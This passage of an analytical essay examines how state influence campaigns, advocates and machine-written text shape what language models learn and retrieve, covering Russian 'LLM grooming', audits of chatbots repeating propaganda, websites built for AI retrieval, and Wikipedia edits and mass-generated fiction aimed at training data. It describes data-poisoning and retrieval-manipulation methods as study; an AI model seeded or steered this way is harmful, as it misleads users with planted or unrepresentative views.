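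Israel had paid for similar work before. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches and ChatGPT* (2025) reports that Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered in September 2025 for a $6 million contract, also through Havas. According to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), Parscale's team and a search-modelling company built nine websites for AI platforms to pick up. They also built a simulated AI platform to test whether it would draw on the sites, and concluded that it was most likely to use material based on solid sources. The Hanover report's academic references are consistent with that conclusion, although a different firm produced the report.

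### What the campaign could achieve

Some evidence suggests that chatbots have used the Hanover reports. Communicate's *Why is Havas Working On Unethical PR for the Israeli Government*, an opinion piece, refers to tests in which ChatGPT and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, cited the institute in reply to neutral questions. A chatbot that cites a page has usually looked it up, so these citations are evidence of retrieval. They do not show how much the reports changed the answers, or whether any model learned from the reports.

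The campaign is much better suited to retrieval than to training. About one web document in eighty reached the final Olmo 3 mix, a rate at which only one or two of the 124 reports would get in. Long, tidy English pages are probably kept more often than average, but even all 124 would be a tiny part of what people have written about Gaza. The figure of 250 documents for planting a backdoor therefore does not apply, because it is for a trigger that is rare in the training data.

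In a search, by contrast, a single page can be enough if its title closely matches what the user typed. A campaign improves its chances by publishing a page for every likely question.

### The dispute over Russian "grooming"

The longest argument about such campaigns concerns the Russian Pravda network, a group of websites in many languages that repackage pro-Kremlin stories. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, notes that the French agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024. The network's huge output and poor quality led some analysts to suspect that its operators were writing for machines. They call this LLM (large language model) grooming, a term for attempts to influence chatbots through training or search.

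In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers to relevant questions. The report drew wide attention, and by November the University of Technology Sydney was asking whether Russia was really grooming AI or people were in a moral panic (UTS, 2025).

Chatbots can repeat Kremlin claims even if nobody has published text to influence them. When reliable outlets haven't covered a subject, a search returns pages from whoever has. Researchers call this gap in reliable coverage a data void. If data voids explain most of the repeated claims, better reporting on neglected subjects would help more than defences against data poisoning.

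The Global Disinformation Index, which monitors online falsehoods, commissioned a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The questions concerned claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Each model repeated the claim in about 70 per cent of its 128 answers about contested or false claims.

One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened. Claude reported the Russian defence ministry's statement but added that it could find no independent confirmation. The testers asked Mistral eight times and got a different answer each time. The answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to presenting it as fact.

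GDI's headline figure includes answers like Claude's, which would not mislead a careful reader. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48 per cent. As a share of all 128 answers, the figures are about 20 per cent for Claude and 34 per cent for Mistral.

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with researchers from NewsGuard to write 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and put them to six chatbots that could search the web. Half of the questions were neutral and half assumed that the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above those results did so more often. A Google spokesperson objected that the questions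 were rare and that many answers marked as failures contained useful context.

The two audits conflict less than their headlines suggest. The stories NPR tested had spread widely, and some concerned events with plenty of reliable coverage, such as the Russian shelling of a historic Ukrainian monastery. GDI deliberately chose subjects without such coverage. The scoring also differed. NPR counted muddled replies among its failures, which made up about a quarter of answers. If only claims presented as true count as failures, one of the two models GDI tested has a higher failure rate than NPR found, and the other has a lower one.

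Both audits mostly concern facts that someone can check, such as whether a village has changed hands. Answers about what the people of eastern Ukraine want are much harder to check, and fact-checkers may never review a paid page that misstates their wishes.

### Separating retrieval from training

Most audits can't show whether grooming has changed a model, because they test chatbots with search switched on, as people normally use them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine and found that almost a fifth of their answers cited sources it attributes to the Russian state. The share was higher when the question favoured Russia. Those citations show which pages the chatbots used, but little about what the models had learned.

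The clearest evidence that retrieval can produce such results comes from *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. The researchers collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited, in 34.6 per cent of cases, sources owned or influenced by a hostile state, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. During Sweden's election the same year, the figure for Russian was 20.9 per cent.

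Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to how the assistants choose sources in each language. A search in Russian turns up Russian state media because they publish so much in Russian. If a covert campaign had caused the gap, its websites should appear often in the citations, but the Pravda network accounted for only 1 per cent of the hostile ones. Nearly all the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The overall rate also did not rise before the election, as it probably would have under a covert campaign.

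The hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects, so data voids do not explain the result either. Most of the answers were factually sound, but readers rarely learned from them that a source belonged to a state. A Russian-speaking voter could therefore get accurate facts without knowing that a state had chosen which ones to emphasize.

The audits in the table count different things, and each allowed the chatbots to search the web.

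| Audit | Subject | What the auditors counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISD | War in Ukraine, five languages | Citations of Russian state-attributed sources | Almost 20% |
| GDI | Claims with little mainstream coverage | Contested claim repeated | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
| GDI | The same | Contested claim presented as true | About 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |
| NPR | 15 false stories, in English | Failure to debunk clearly | About 25% |
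| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvian election | Citations of hostile-state sources | 34.6% (Russian), 9.8% (English), 4.0% (Latvian) |

The study in Riga counted citations, which record what an assistant looked up, so it could not detect influence from training. Russian state media may also have shaped the models' parameters, as Chinese scripts seem to have done. DFRLab found Pravda pages in Common Crawl, which shows that the network's text can reach the raw material for training, but not that it changed a model.

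GDI ran a more direct test by blocking a list of 191 suspect sites from Claude's searches and asking again. Without the block, those sites turned up in the searches for 30 of 34 answers, and with it in only one. Yet Claude agreed with the false claim about as often, in 10 of the 34 cases in one condition and 13 in the other. These numbers are too small to settle anything. Other websites may have repeated the same claims, or Claude may have relied on what it learned in training, though training is an unlikely source for very recent claims, such as the claim that a village fell in July 2026.

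The Llama experiment by Waight and colleagues avoids the problem because the versions of the model differed only in their training text, so search could not have caused the difference in their answers. It remains the best evidence that a government's text can change a model's answers through training, but it tested the effect of tens of thousands of articles in a language the model barely knew.

A company can keep a false claim out of its search summaries more easily than it can remove one from a trained model, although later training may weaken it. After NPR told Microsoft which questions its search summaries had got wrong, those questions stopped producing a summary. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that chatbots make more errors where doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Wack and other researchers have also found that adding fact-checking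 articles to the training data may greatly improve models' answers on such subjects.

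## Advocates who write to pass their values to AI systems

Some people write for AI systems because they want future models to share their values. This is strategic authorship, but these advocates mostly mean what they write, unlike the tenth author, who wrote 1.0 when he believed 0.7. They also explain their purpose in public, which state campaigns seldom do.

### Writing to be represented

In *You Should Write More Online* (2024), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that people who stop publishing are erasing their "facts, values, preferences, goals, identity" from future language models. Some had stopped because a model might identify them from their style, or because they objected to companies training on their work. Gwern thinks they lose more than they gain. He gives up little by writing, and in return every developer makes its models a little more like him and more useful to him.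 He would pay to have his website included in training corpora.

Gwern also thinks that early text may matter most. Developers increasingly train models on text that earlier models produced, so the human writing in the first corpora could influence all later models. His own case offers some evidence that a single author can influence models. By his account, current models sometimes adopt a mentor character called "Gwern" when a conversation turns to what language models are, and one observer traces the character to his early essays on GPT-3. This evidence is anecdotal, and he was one of very few people writing seriously on that subject at the time.

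The economist Tyler Cowen has taken up the idea. According to The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, he wants to influence what chatbots tell people and sees a chance of intellectual immortality. He advises writers to record "what upsets you, what you really treasure". Writers who follow this advice give AI systems the same kind of evidence that Russell valued in novels.

The magazine also quotes Gwern suggesting that people write "for the persona you'd like to become". A short-tempered man who did this might write as if he were patient. An AI system learning from his writing could correctly infer that he values patience, but it would overestimate how much he gives up to be patient.

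### Stories about well-behaved AI

Other advocates care less about being represented than about how models behave. They often use the word "hyperstition" for a fiction that helps make itself true. Their main evidence is the experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which accounts of good AI conduct in the training text made models choose misaligned actions less often.

Aaron Silverbook worries about the many stories in which AI betrays humanity. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, he guessed that a training corpus of a trillion words contains about a billion words of fiction about AI, with 700 million showing AI misbehaving and 300 million showing it behaving well. A language model can write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, so he could double the amount of fiction about good AI by generating 3,000 books for about $7,000.

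The idea started as a joke. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, helped write a sceptical post about hyperstition, which ended by remarking that if the theory were true, a few thousand books about good AI would solve the whole problem. He later gave Silverbook $5,000 to produce them. His *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) says that nobody had yet worked out how to get the books into training corpora.

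Silverbook's first progress report, *Silicon Morality Plays*, announced 5,000 novels. The novels retell existing plots because the models wrote shapeless stories when they had to invent their own. In one, Huckleberry Finn has a helpful AI companion who never turns evil.

He then generated 40,000 short stories about angelic beings who always help people. A group called Geodesic Research trained a model on stories like these and told it that it was one of the beings. The second report, *Special Persona Training*, describes the results as mildly positive. Dense, repetitive statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better than the stories, and Silverbook became more pessimistic about using fiction. Tice and colleagues had also found fiction less effective.

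The quantity of text is another obstacle. Silverbook's extra 300 million words would make up 0.03 per cent of a trillion-word corpus, about a thirtieth of the share that Tice and colleagues spread throughout training. A smaller share was enough when added at the end of training, but only a developer can add text at that stage.

Animal advocates have also used this method. Hyperstition for Animals' *Writing Competition* offered $100 for each of the ten best essays on why AI should care about animals. Entrants had to write the essays themselves but could submit as many as they liked. The organisers hoped to change what looks "normal" to future models by "flooding the open web" with persuasive arguments.

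Two organisations, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) and Sentient Futures, run a website that turns a visitor's prompt into an essay or story about AI that protects animals or digital minds (software that might have experiences that matter morally). Their announcement, *Make the future non-human beings deserve*, offers $5,000 in prizes for the pieces that score highest on a "compassion probe", which measures how strongly a text activates patterns associated with compassion inside a language model. The organisers plan to offer the best pieces to AI companies for use in midtraining.

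### The Wikipedia experiment

An advocate who edits Wikipedia has less trouble getting their writing into a training corpus, because most developers train on Wikipedia. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 edits by the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add sourced passages about animal welfare to articles on restaurant chains, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. They concluded that the edits measurably change how language models handle animal welfare. The researchers disclose that they are not neutral, since Brazilek works at CaML and Gnauck is affiliated with the volunteer group.

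They used three methods. The first, TrackStar, compares how training on each of two texts would change a model's parameters. A passage scores highly for a question when the two would push the parameters in similar directions. The researchers paired 36 of the animal-welfare sections with other sections from the same articles, then scored all 72 against 80 questions about animal welfare and 90 about other matters, such as how many stores a supermarket has. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the animal-welfare sections made up 68 per cent of the five highest-scoring passages for the animal-welfare questions and 52 per cent for the other questions. Chance would give 50 per cent.

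The second method, MAGIC, estimates how a model would have differed if one document had been missing from its training. The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 118 of the volunteers' passages and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. They worked backwards through the training to estimate how much worse the model would predict each question without a given passage. For the animal-welfare questions, the volunteers had written all ten of the most influential passages, a result that held across five runs with the documents in different orders. For the other questions, they had written between four and six of the top ten. The passages that most consistently ranked highest contained specific, dated facts, such as a supermarket's commitment to cage-free eggs by 2027.

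For the third test, the researchers trained one copy of the small model on the volunteers' passages and another on the random ones, then compared the two copies' perplexity on animal-welfare text. A perplexity of 8 means, roughly, that predicting the next word is as hard for the model as picking among eight equally likely words. The first copy scored 8.4 and the second 12.4. The original model scored 11.9, so most of the difference came from the first copy's improvement.

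Any writing about animal welfare might have produced the same results, because all three tests compared the volunteers' passages only with passages on other subjects. Even an egg producer's brochure praising its treatment of hens might have scored as well. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they would need animal-welfare text by other authors to find out. Training on a text helps a model predict similar text, whatever cause the author supports. In the third test, the copy trained on the random passages scored 11.4 on those passages, while the copy trained on the volunteers' passages scored 16.1 (lower is better).

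The third test may also measure memorization of the training text. The paper's abstract describes the test text as held out from training, but according to its description of the method, the researchers tested each copy on the same two sets of passages they had used for training.

A larger difficulty is that predicting words about animals differs from caring about them. A model can learn that "cage-free" tends to come before "eggs" without learning any position on whether hens matter. Brazilek soon made this objection to her own earlier method. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) report that differences in perplexity between two kinds of animal-welfare writing almost disappeared once both used the same vocabulary, so the models had been learning the words rather than the position.

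Brazilek and Dunn therefore wrote 50 questions, each with two possible answers that shared nearly all their animal-welfare vocabulary but reached different conclusions. Two models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, preferred the answer more favourable to animals on 48 of the 50 questions before any extra training. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on sets of 100 short passages that differed in style, and measured how strongly each model preferred the favourable answers.

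| Passages used for fine-tuning | Preference score, 1-billion-parameter model | Preference score, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Moral terms, such as "cruelty" | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same scenes in procedural terms | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Hedged statements | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| The same scenes without hedging | 0.81 | 0.68 |

The score is the difference between the average log-probabilities that a model gives to the words of the two answers, so a higher score means a stronger preference for the answer that favours animals. Passages in neutral, procedural language weakened the small model's preference but strengthened the larger one's. Wikipedia requires neutral language, so the volunteers' edits probably resemble these passages more than the ones about cruelty. The edits may teach a model which supermarkets made which promises without much changing its view of hens.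 Brazilek and Dunn did not test the edits this way. They cite related work in which post-training for helpfulness weakened a concern for animals that researchers had instilled.

Brazilek and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the edits have already shaped the leading commercial models. They accept that a document's influence shrinks as the corpus grows, but point out that developers give Wikipedia extra weight and train on it more than once. With a weight of 3, three passes, and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens in place of the 1 trillion they assume for their small model, they calculate

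dilution = 15 / (3 × 3 × 1) ≈ 1.7

They round this up to between two and five, and argue that a signal as strong as theirs would survive it.

The calculation has the wrong starting point, because the small model in their experiments learned from the edits in a set of 236 documents, half of which were edits, and not as part of a trillion tokens. If the 118 passages average 300 tokens each (an invented figure), even nine readings of each come to about 0.000002 per cent of 15 trillion tokens. The lowest dose in the carmaker experiment by Graf and colleagues was about 500 times higher.

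The researchers also argue that news reports and press releases reinforce the edits by repeating the same facts. But a model could learn those facts from these other sources even if nobody had edited Wikipedia. The edits may well have more influence through retrieval, when a chatbot looks up the article on a restaurant chain to answer a question about it, but the study did not test this.

### Alexander's dilemma

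In Astral Codex Ten's *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander asks whether a good essay in favour of atheism would make future AIs more likely to be atheists. He thinks it probably wouldn't, because developers will train their models to be neutral about religion, and this training will outweigh anything in the corpus. He also considers what would happen if the training didn't outweigh the corpus.

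If the AI takes a weighted average of everything people have written about religion, Alexander's essay would have almost no effect. Only someone who publishes on Silverbook's scale could make a difference. If the AI instead thinks the question through for itself, a superintelligent one would soon get far beyond his essay. Writing for AI makes sense only if the AI does something between the two, and Alexander doubts that any theory of how AI forms its views gives that result.

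Religion is an unfavourable example for the writer, because people have written about it for thousands of years. If a learner weighs evidence subject by subject, an essay on atheism might be one document in ten million, while an essay on how to treat digital minds might be one in a hundred. CaML and Sentient Futures describe existing text on digital minds as extremely scarce. This is a good reply to the first half of the dilemma, but it means that an essay has the most influence where the learner has the least other evidence to check it against. The learner could then mistake one eccentric author's views for everyone's.

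The second half of the dilemma applies to arguments, which a superior reasoner could produce without help, but much less to testimony. A machine cannot work out by reasoning alone whether the residents of a particular street would rather have a playground or parking. It has to learn this from them, and their writing is one source. Similarly, an essay arguing that people should care about animals can be good evidence that its author does, even if the argument itself is useless to the machine.

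Alexander considers an AI that consults all humans, living and dead, on questions that reasoning leaves open. He asks whether a person's whole career of writing would really be a better way to consult them than a short list of their moral opinions. One advantage of lists is that everyone's can be the same length. But a list covers only the questions its author thought of, whereas twenty years of letters also record how a person reacted to events they hadn't expected.

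Gwern hopes that writers' influence will compound as each generation of models passes on what it absorbed from the one before. The American Scholar notes, however, that models may rely less on human ideas as they learn to reason. In that case, the alignment researcher Adam Scholl told the magazine, writers would have "an overall rather uninspiring amount of influence". Tice and colleagues found that a little text seen late in training can outweigh much more text seen early. This is some evidence against compounding, though they studied single models and not a series of them.

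People may write for AI without expecting much influence. The American Scholar and Gwern both compare it to voting, which people do although one vote almost never decides an election. But an election gives each voter one ballot, while an enthusiast can submit fifty entries to a contest with no entry limit.

### Whether sincere advocacy distorts the record

Advocates can fairly say that they are reporting values they hold. People have always written to persuade, and the record was never a balanced sample of opinion. It wouldn't become neutral if advocates stayed silent, because food companies would still publish their own accounts of how they treat animals. Animals can't write, so their interests appear in the record only when people write about them.

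The objection is that the amount of advocacy reflects effort and money, not how many people agree. By Silverbook's own estimates, 30 per cent of the fiction about AI showed it behaving well before his project (300 million of a billion words). His project, on which he spent $7,000, adds another 300 million such words and raises the share to 46 per cent (600 million of 1.3 billion). A learner that took fiction as a sign of what people expect from AI would conclude from one man's project that people had become much more hopeful.

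The Washington Examiner's *Wikipedia donations go toward paying liberal activists to rewrite articles* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, gave the activist group Art+Feminism about $405,000 between 2024 and 2025. The newspaper says that the foundation's grantees know Wikipedia influences AI models and want to use that influence.

Sincere authors can also misstate how sure they are. Brazilek and Dunn advise people who write about animal welfare to put "The animals suffer" rather than "the animals may suffer", because hedging weakens the effect on a model. Someone who thinks that shrimp probably feel pain, and who follows this advice, overstates her confidence in order to influence the model. Her text then omits her uncertainty, which an AI system would need to learn how people weigh a possible harm to shrimp against a definite cost to fishermen.

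Alexander is uneasy about the whole aim. He distinguishes the basic rules that let people with different goals live together, such as freedom and fairness, from each person's own goals. In his view, an AI would already need the basic rules before it thought of consulting anyone, and people should not impose their personal goals on others. When an acquaintance who was collecting hundreds of great books to train an AI on invited him to recommend one, he could not think of any he would recommend without reservation.

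The harm advocacy does to the record depends a good deal on its form. Accurate Wikipedia edits do the least harm, because each one cites a source and other editors can correct or delete it. For example, a true report that a supermarket promised to stop selling eggs from caged hens gives an AI system a fact about the company and a hint that enough customers cared to make the promise worthwhile.

Accurate edits can still distort emphasis. Brazilek and colleagues write that the volunteers deliberately give animal welfare more prominence. In comments on *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a summary of the study posted on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that Wikipedia exists to describe its subjects neutrally, not to spread propaganda. A defender replied that the additions make articles more balanced, and mentioned an article that documents abuse on farms approved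 by a British food-standards scheme. Both may be right, because every addition can improve its own article while the choice of which hundred articles to improve still reflects the priorities of a few people. A learner that treats the result as the considered judgment of all Wikipedia's editors will overestimate how many of them share those priorities.

Hidden coordination makes this error worse. When ten editors independently decide that a passage belongs in an article, their agreement is evidence that it does, but if one of them privately recruited the other nine, a learner that counts ten opinions is counting one opinion ten times. Wikipedia already forbids recruiting people to influence its decisions, though editors disagree about how far the ban extends.

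In 2022 Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel that settles disputes between editors, ruled on a group called Guerrilla Skepticism, whose members had coordinated their edits off the site. *Skeptics given heavenly judgement* (JPxG, 2022) reports that the committee barred one editor from writing about living people connected with the sceptical movement. It did not ban the group, but advised it to organise on Wikipedia, where others could see its activity. *Gaming the Wiki System* (Jewish Journal) describes a harsher penalty for an editor who lost all access for making edits about Israel and Palestine requested on an outside channel, and for encouraging others to get round the site's restrictions. The committee objected to secrecy and recruitment more than to strong opinions.

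Openness on Wikipedia does not help a language model much, however. Editors' names and discussions are on separate pages from the article, and a corpus usually contains only the article's text. A model trained on that text can't distinguish an organised group's addition from a passing reader's, even if the group has declared everything it did.

Mass-produced fiction is the weakest evidence of the three. Nobody can check a story for accuracy, and no other editor can remove it. One person's view can also appear in thousands of model-written stories that hardly anyone has read. Under the guidance on one story generator, *Write the Future Sentient Beings Deserve*, contributors should not mention training data or the project in the text. The reason may be innocent, since such remarks would spoil the story. But once somebody copies the story to another site, nothing in it shows that it came from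 a campaign.

The same stories do little damage when advocates give them directly to developers. CaML and Sentient Futures released *Selected Stories*, a dataset of six prize-winning entries from one of their contests, for uses such as fine-tuning. A developer who trains on it knows who chose the stories and why, and can use them as examples of how an AI should behave without counting them as evidence of what the public thinks.

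## Machine-written text in the evidence about human values

Governments and advocates probably publish only a small part of the machine-written text on the web. Much of the rest comes from people saving time, such as a roofer who needs a page about gutters or a customer who wants help with a letter of complaint. These people don't care what a learner will conclude from their text, but a learner that takes every sentence as its author's opinion will misread it too, because some of the opinions came from a model.

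### How much web text is machine-written

About a quarter of web pages now contain text that a language model wrote or edited. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from the 71 snapshots that Common Crawl published between January 2019 and August 2026, and estimated the share in the last one at 24 per cent. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

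Visokay and colleagues found these pages with detectors, programs that use patterns in the wording to estimate whether a model was involved. Their main detector, Open Pangram, identified 72 per cent of the fully machine-written English texts in a public test set, but only 36 per cent of machine-written texts in other languages. Among pages from before 2022, nearly all of which people must have written, it still flagged 4.5 per cent of those in English only and 28.5 per cent of those that combined English with another language. Visokay and colleagues ran a second detector of a different design on the English pages, then corrected the counts for missed machine-written text and false alarms.

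After correction, the share was 33 per cent for English-only pages and 17 per cent for pages with no English. It was 29.5 per cent on .com addresses, 14.6 per cent on .org, and about 6 per cent on .edu and .gov.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a much lower figure in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center. They ran Open Pangram on 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl, and it flagged 10 per cent of those collected in July 2026. It flagged more than a third of the pages in that snapshot that were published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

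### How detector errors distort the figures

The share of pages that a detector flags depends on the true share and on both kinds of error:

flagged share = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the true share of machine-written pages, s is the fraction of them that the detector catches, and f is the fraction of human-written pages that it flags by mistake. Suppose models wrote 2 per cent of the posts on a forum, and a detector catches 98 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It flags 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.9 per cent of all posts. This estimate is almost double the true share, and people wrote half of the flagged posts. If models had written half of the posts, the same detector would flag 50 per cent, which matches the true share.

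In Pew's figures, the detector flagged 0.76 per cent of .gov pages in early 2026, compared with 0.41 per cent in early 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The later figure represents about five of 669 pages, which is too few to show whether government sites have changed.

Detector errors explain only a little of the gap between the two studies. Rearranging the formula gives p = (flagged share − f) / (s − f). The Pew Research Center found that Open Pangram flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT. If it caught 72 per cent of machine-written pages, Pew's 10 per cent becomes (0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01), or 12.7 per cent, still far below 33. To close the gap, the detector would have to miss more than 70 per cent of the pages that Visokay and colleagues count. It might well miss that many, because they count pages that a model only edited, and their higher rate of false alarms suggests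 that they set the detector to react to weaker signs. Each percentage therefore depends heavily on what the study counts as machine-written. In both studies, the share is rising and is highest on .com addresses.

### New articles, press releases and complaints

The share is much higher among newly published articles. *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (Axios, 2026) reports that the marketing firm Graphite sampled 55,400 English articles and lists published between January 2020 and March 2026. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, models had written most of the text in 35.9 per cent of new articles. The figure reached 48 per cent after two years and has stayed near half since early 2025.

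Graphite used three commercial detectors. Its *Five Percent* reports that they wrongly flagged between 1.4 and 1.8 per cent of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT as machine-written. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* reports that they missed, on average, less than 2 per cent of machine-written articles. But Graphite measured misses on articles it had generated itself, and detectors may do worse on drafts that somebody has reworked. Estimates in an earlier version of the study were 3.3 percentage points higher. That version relied on one detector with a false-positive rate of 4.2 per cent, as Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reported.

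The machine-written share of all web pages can keep rising while the share among new articles stays at half, because new pages keep being added to old ones. But this doesn't explain why the rise across the whole web has sped up, so other kinds of page must be contributing, or the detectors must differ in what they catch.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers specific kinds of document up to September 2024. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of American newspapers that found AI use mostly in small local papers. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of peer reviews that were AI-generated at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that forbids reviewers to generate their reviews with AI.

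| Kind of text | Size of the whole sample | Date of the estimate | Machine-written or machine-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages in all languages (Visokay and colleagues) | 5.1 million | August 2026 | 24% of pages |
| Web pages in English (Bestvater and colleagues) | 490,000 | July 2026 | 10% of pages |
| New articles in English (Graphite) | 55,400 | Early 2025 to March 2026 | About 50% of articles |
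| American newspaper articles (audit cited by Visokay and colleagues) | 186,000 | Summer 2025 | About 9% of articles |
| Peer reviews at ICLR (Abdulhai and colleagues) | 75,000 | 2026 conference | 21% of reviews |
| Corporate press releases (Liang and colleagues) | 537,413 | Late 2024 | Up to 24% of text |
| United Nations press releases (Liang and colleagues) | 15,919 | Late 2024 | Almost 14% of text |
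| Consumer complaints about financial services (Liang and colleagues) | 687,241 | Late 2024 | About 18% of text |

These studies give no separate figures for café reviews, forum posts or Wikipedia articles, where people often say what they like and what they think is right. The closest text they measure is consumer complaints, which record people getting upset about what others do, and Russell valued writing for that reason. By late 2024, models had helped write nearly a fifth of the complaint text.

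### What people read and what models train on

Much machine-written text may have few readers. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by PageRank, which can be read as the share of time a person clicking links at random would spend on each site. The top tier has about 900 sites, including Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Over the whole period, those sites held 4 per cent of the pages but accounted for 30 per cent of that time. In August 2026, 11.6 per cent of their pages were machine-written, the smallest share of any tier, compared with 27.5 per cent in the lowest tier, which includes hair salons, dog walkers and personal sites. The two lowest tiers account for nearly four fifths of the growth in machine-written text since 2021.

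People also find articles through search engines and chatbots. Graphite reports that about half of new articles are machine-written, but that these mostly do not appear in Google or ChatGPT.

Training does not favour popular pages in this way unless the developer designs it to. But the 24 per cent figure does not give the share in a training corpus, because developers filter out most of what a crawl collects. A developer that favours well-rated pages may exclude much of the text from obscure sites. But machine prose is usually fluent, and filters that select for format and fluency may keep it more often than a clumsy but sincere post.

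A corpus drawn from many years of crawls contains a great deal of text from before 2022, which dilutes the machine-written part. This helps little with questions that people began to argue about only recently, because most of the writing about them is new.

### Whose values the text expresses

Suppose the café owner asks a chatbot for fifty five-star reviews and specifies nothing else. The reasons given in the reviews then come from the model. If thirty of the reviews praise the quiet, that reflects what the model tends to write by default after post-training. If Ana instead tells the chatbot that she loved the quiet but her coffee was cold, and asks it to put this politely, the judgments in the review are hers. Most machine-written text probably falls between these two cases.

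Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, measured how the blend of human and AI writing changes with what the writer supplies. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each considered three political proposals, and for each one rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT received either the rating, the reasons or the paragraph, and wrote its own paragraph. The participants edited this paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 qualities, such as confidence and anger, without knowing that AI might be involved.

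The model changed readers' impressions of the writer less when the writer supplied more, but it still changed them when it was given a full paragraph. Readers scored 20 qualities from 0 to 100, and the average difference between a person's own paragraph and the model's was 10.5 points when the model had only the agreement rating and 10.2 when it had the list of reasons. When it had the full paragraph, the difference was 6.0 points if the researchers had told it to improve the text and 4.8 if they had told it to rewrite it.

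The model's standards can also replace the writer's. Abdulhai and colleagues compared reviews of about 9,000 ICLR papers, each with one review that a detector classed as fully human-written and one that it classed as fully machine-written. The machine-written reviews gave scores a full point higher on average. They focused less on whether a paper was clear and significant, and more on whether its results were reproducible and its methods would work at larger scale. An AI that learned from these reviews what scientists value in research would partly learn what language models tend to praise. One weakness of the comparison is that another language model sorted the reviews' comments into categories, and it may have treated the two kinds of prose differently.

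### Less variety than among people

If 60 per cent of a city's residents approve of street cameras and 40 per cent object, two residents picked at random agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If a model always gives the most common answer, any two of its answers match. A learner reading a thousand of those answers would get the majority view right but would have no evidence that anyone objects.

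*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes this kind of comparison on three large opinion surveys. The researchers told four models to answer as members of particular demographic groups and compared the variety of their answers with that of real respondents. Variety fell short most on the World Values Survey, the only one of the three to cover many countries, though the shortfall also depended on the model. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on more than about 3,000 examples of real people's answers, variety came within 10 per cent of the human level for all twelve combinations of model and survey.

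Language models therefore need not produce a narrow range of opinions. But the remedy requires several thousand honest answers from the population in question, and someone who has those needs the model's answers less. A model can also produce the right amount of variety but the wrong opinions. One that reported 40 residents in favour of the cameras and 60 against would match the 52 per cent exactly, so the researchers also checked how closely the answers themselves matched.

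Giving a model many different characters to play does not necessarily make its answers as varied as those of real people. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) compares 1,144 invented people, played by each of several models, with 2,058 real ones on questions about personality and morals. The invented people formed a few clusters near the middle of the human range, and hardly any had the unusual combinations of answers found at its edges. The best model covered about 80 per cent of the real people's positions and the worst about 6 per cent, and adding more characters did not fix the problem.

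Free-form answers show a similar pattern. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) measures how similar in meaning the answers are when people and 23 models get the same prompts in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.857 among a single model's answers and 0.657 among people's. People's answers were more alike than the models' only in Basque. Comparing one model's repeated answers with those of about three different people would be an unfair test of creativity, but it is better suited to judging evidence about human values, because thousands of people ask the same chatbot to write for them.

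*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) challenges this line of research. Models share habits of length and phrasing, which can cause scoring software to rate two different ideas as similar. Models may also give similar answers because people do. For example, many models choose a river when asked for a metaphor about time, and most people might choose it too. Testing this explanation requires a reliable set of human answers. The researchers tried to collect some from online workers, but suspected that models had written most of them and left them out of the results.

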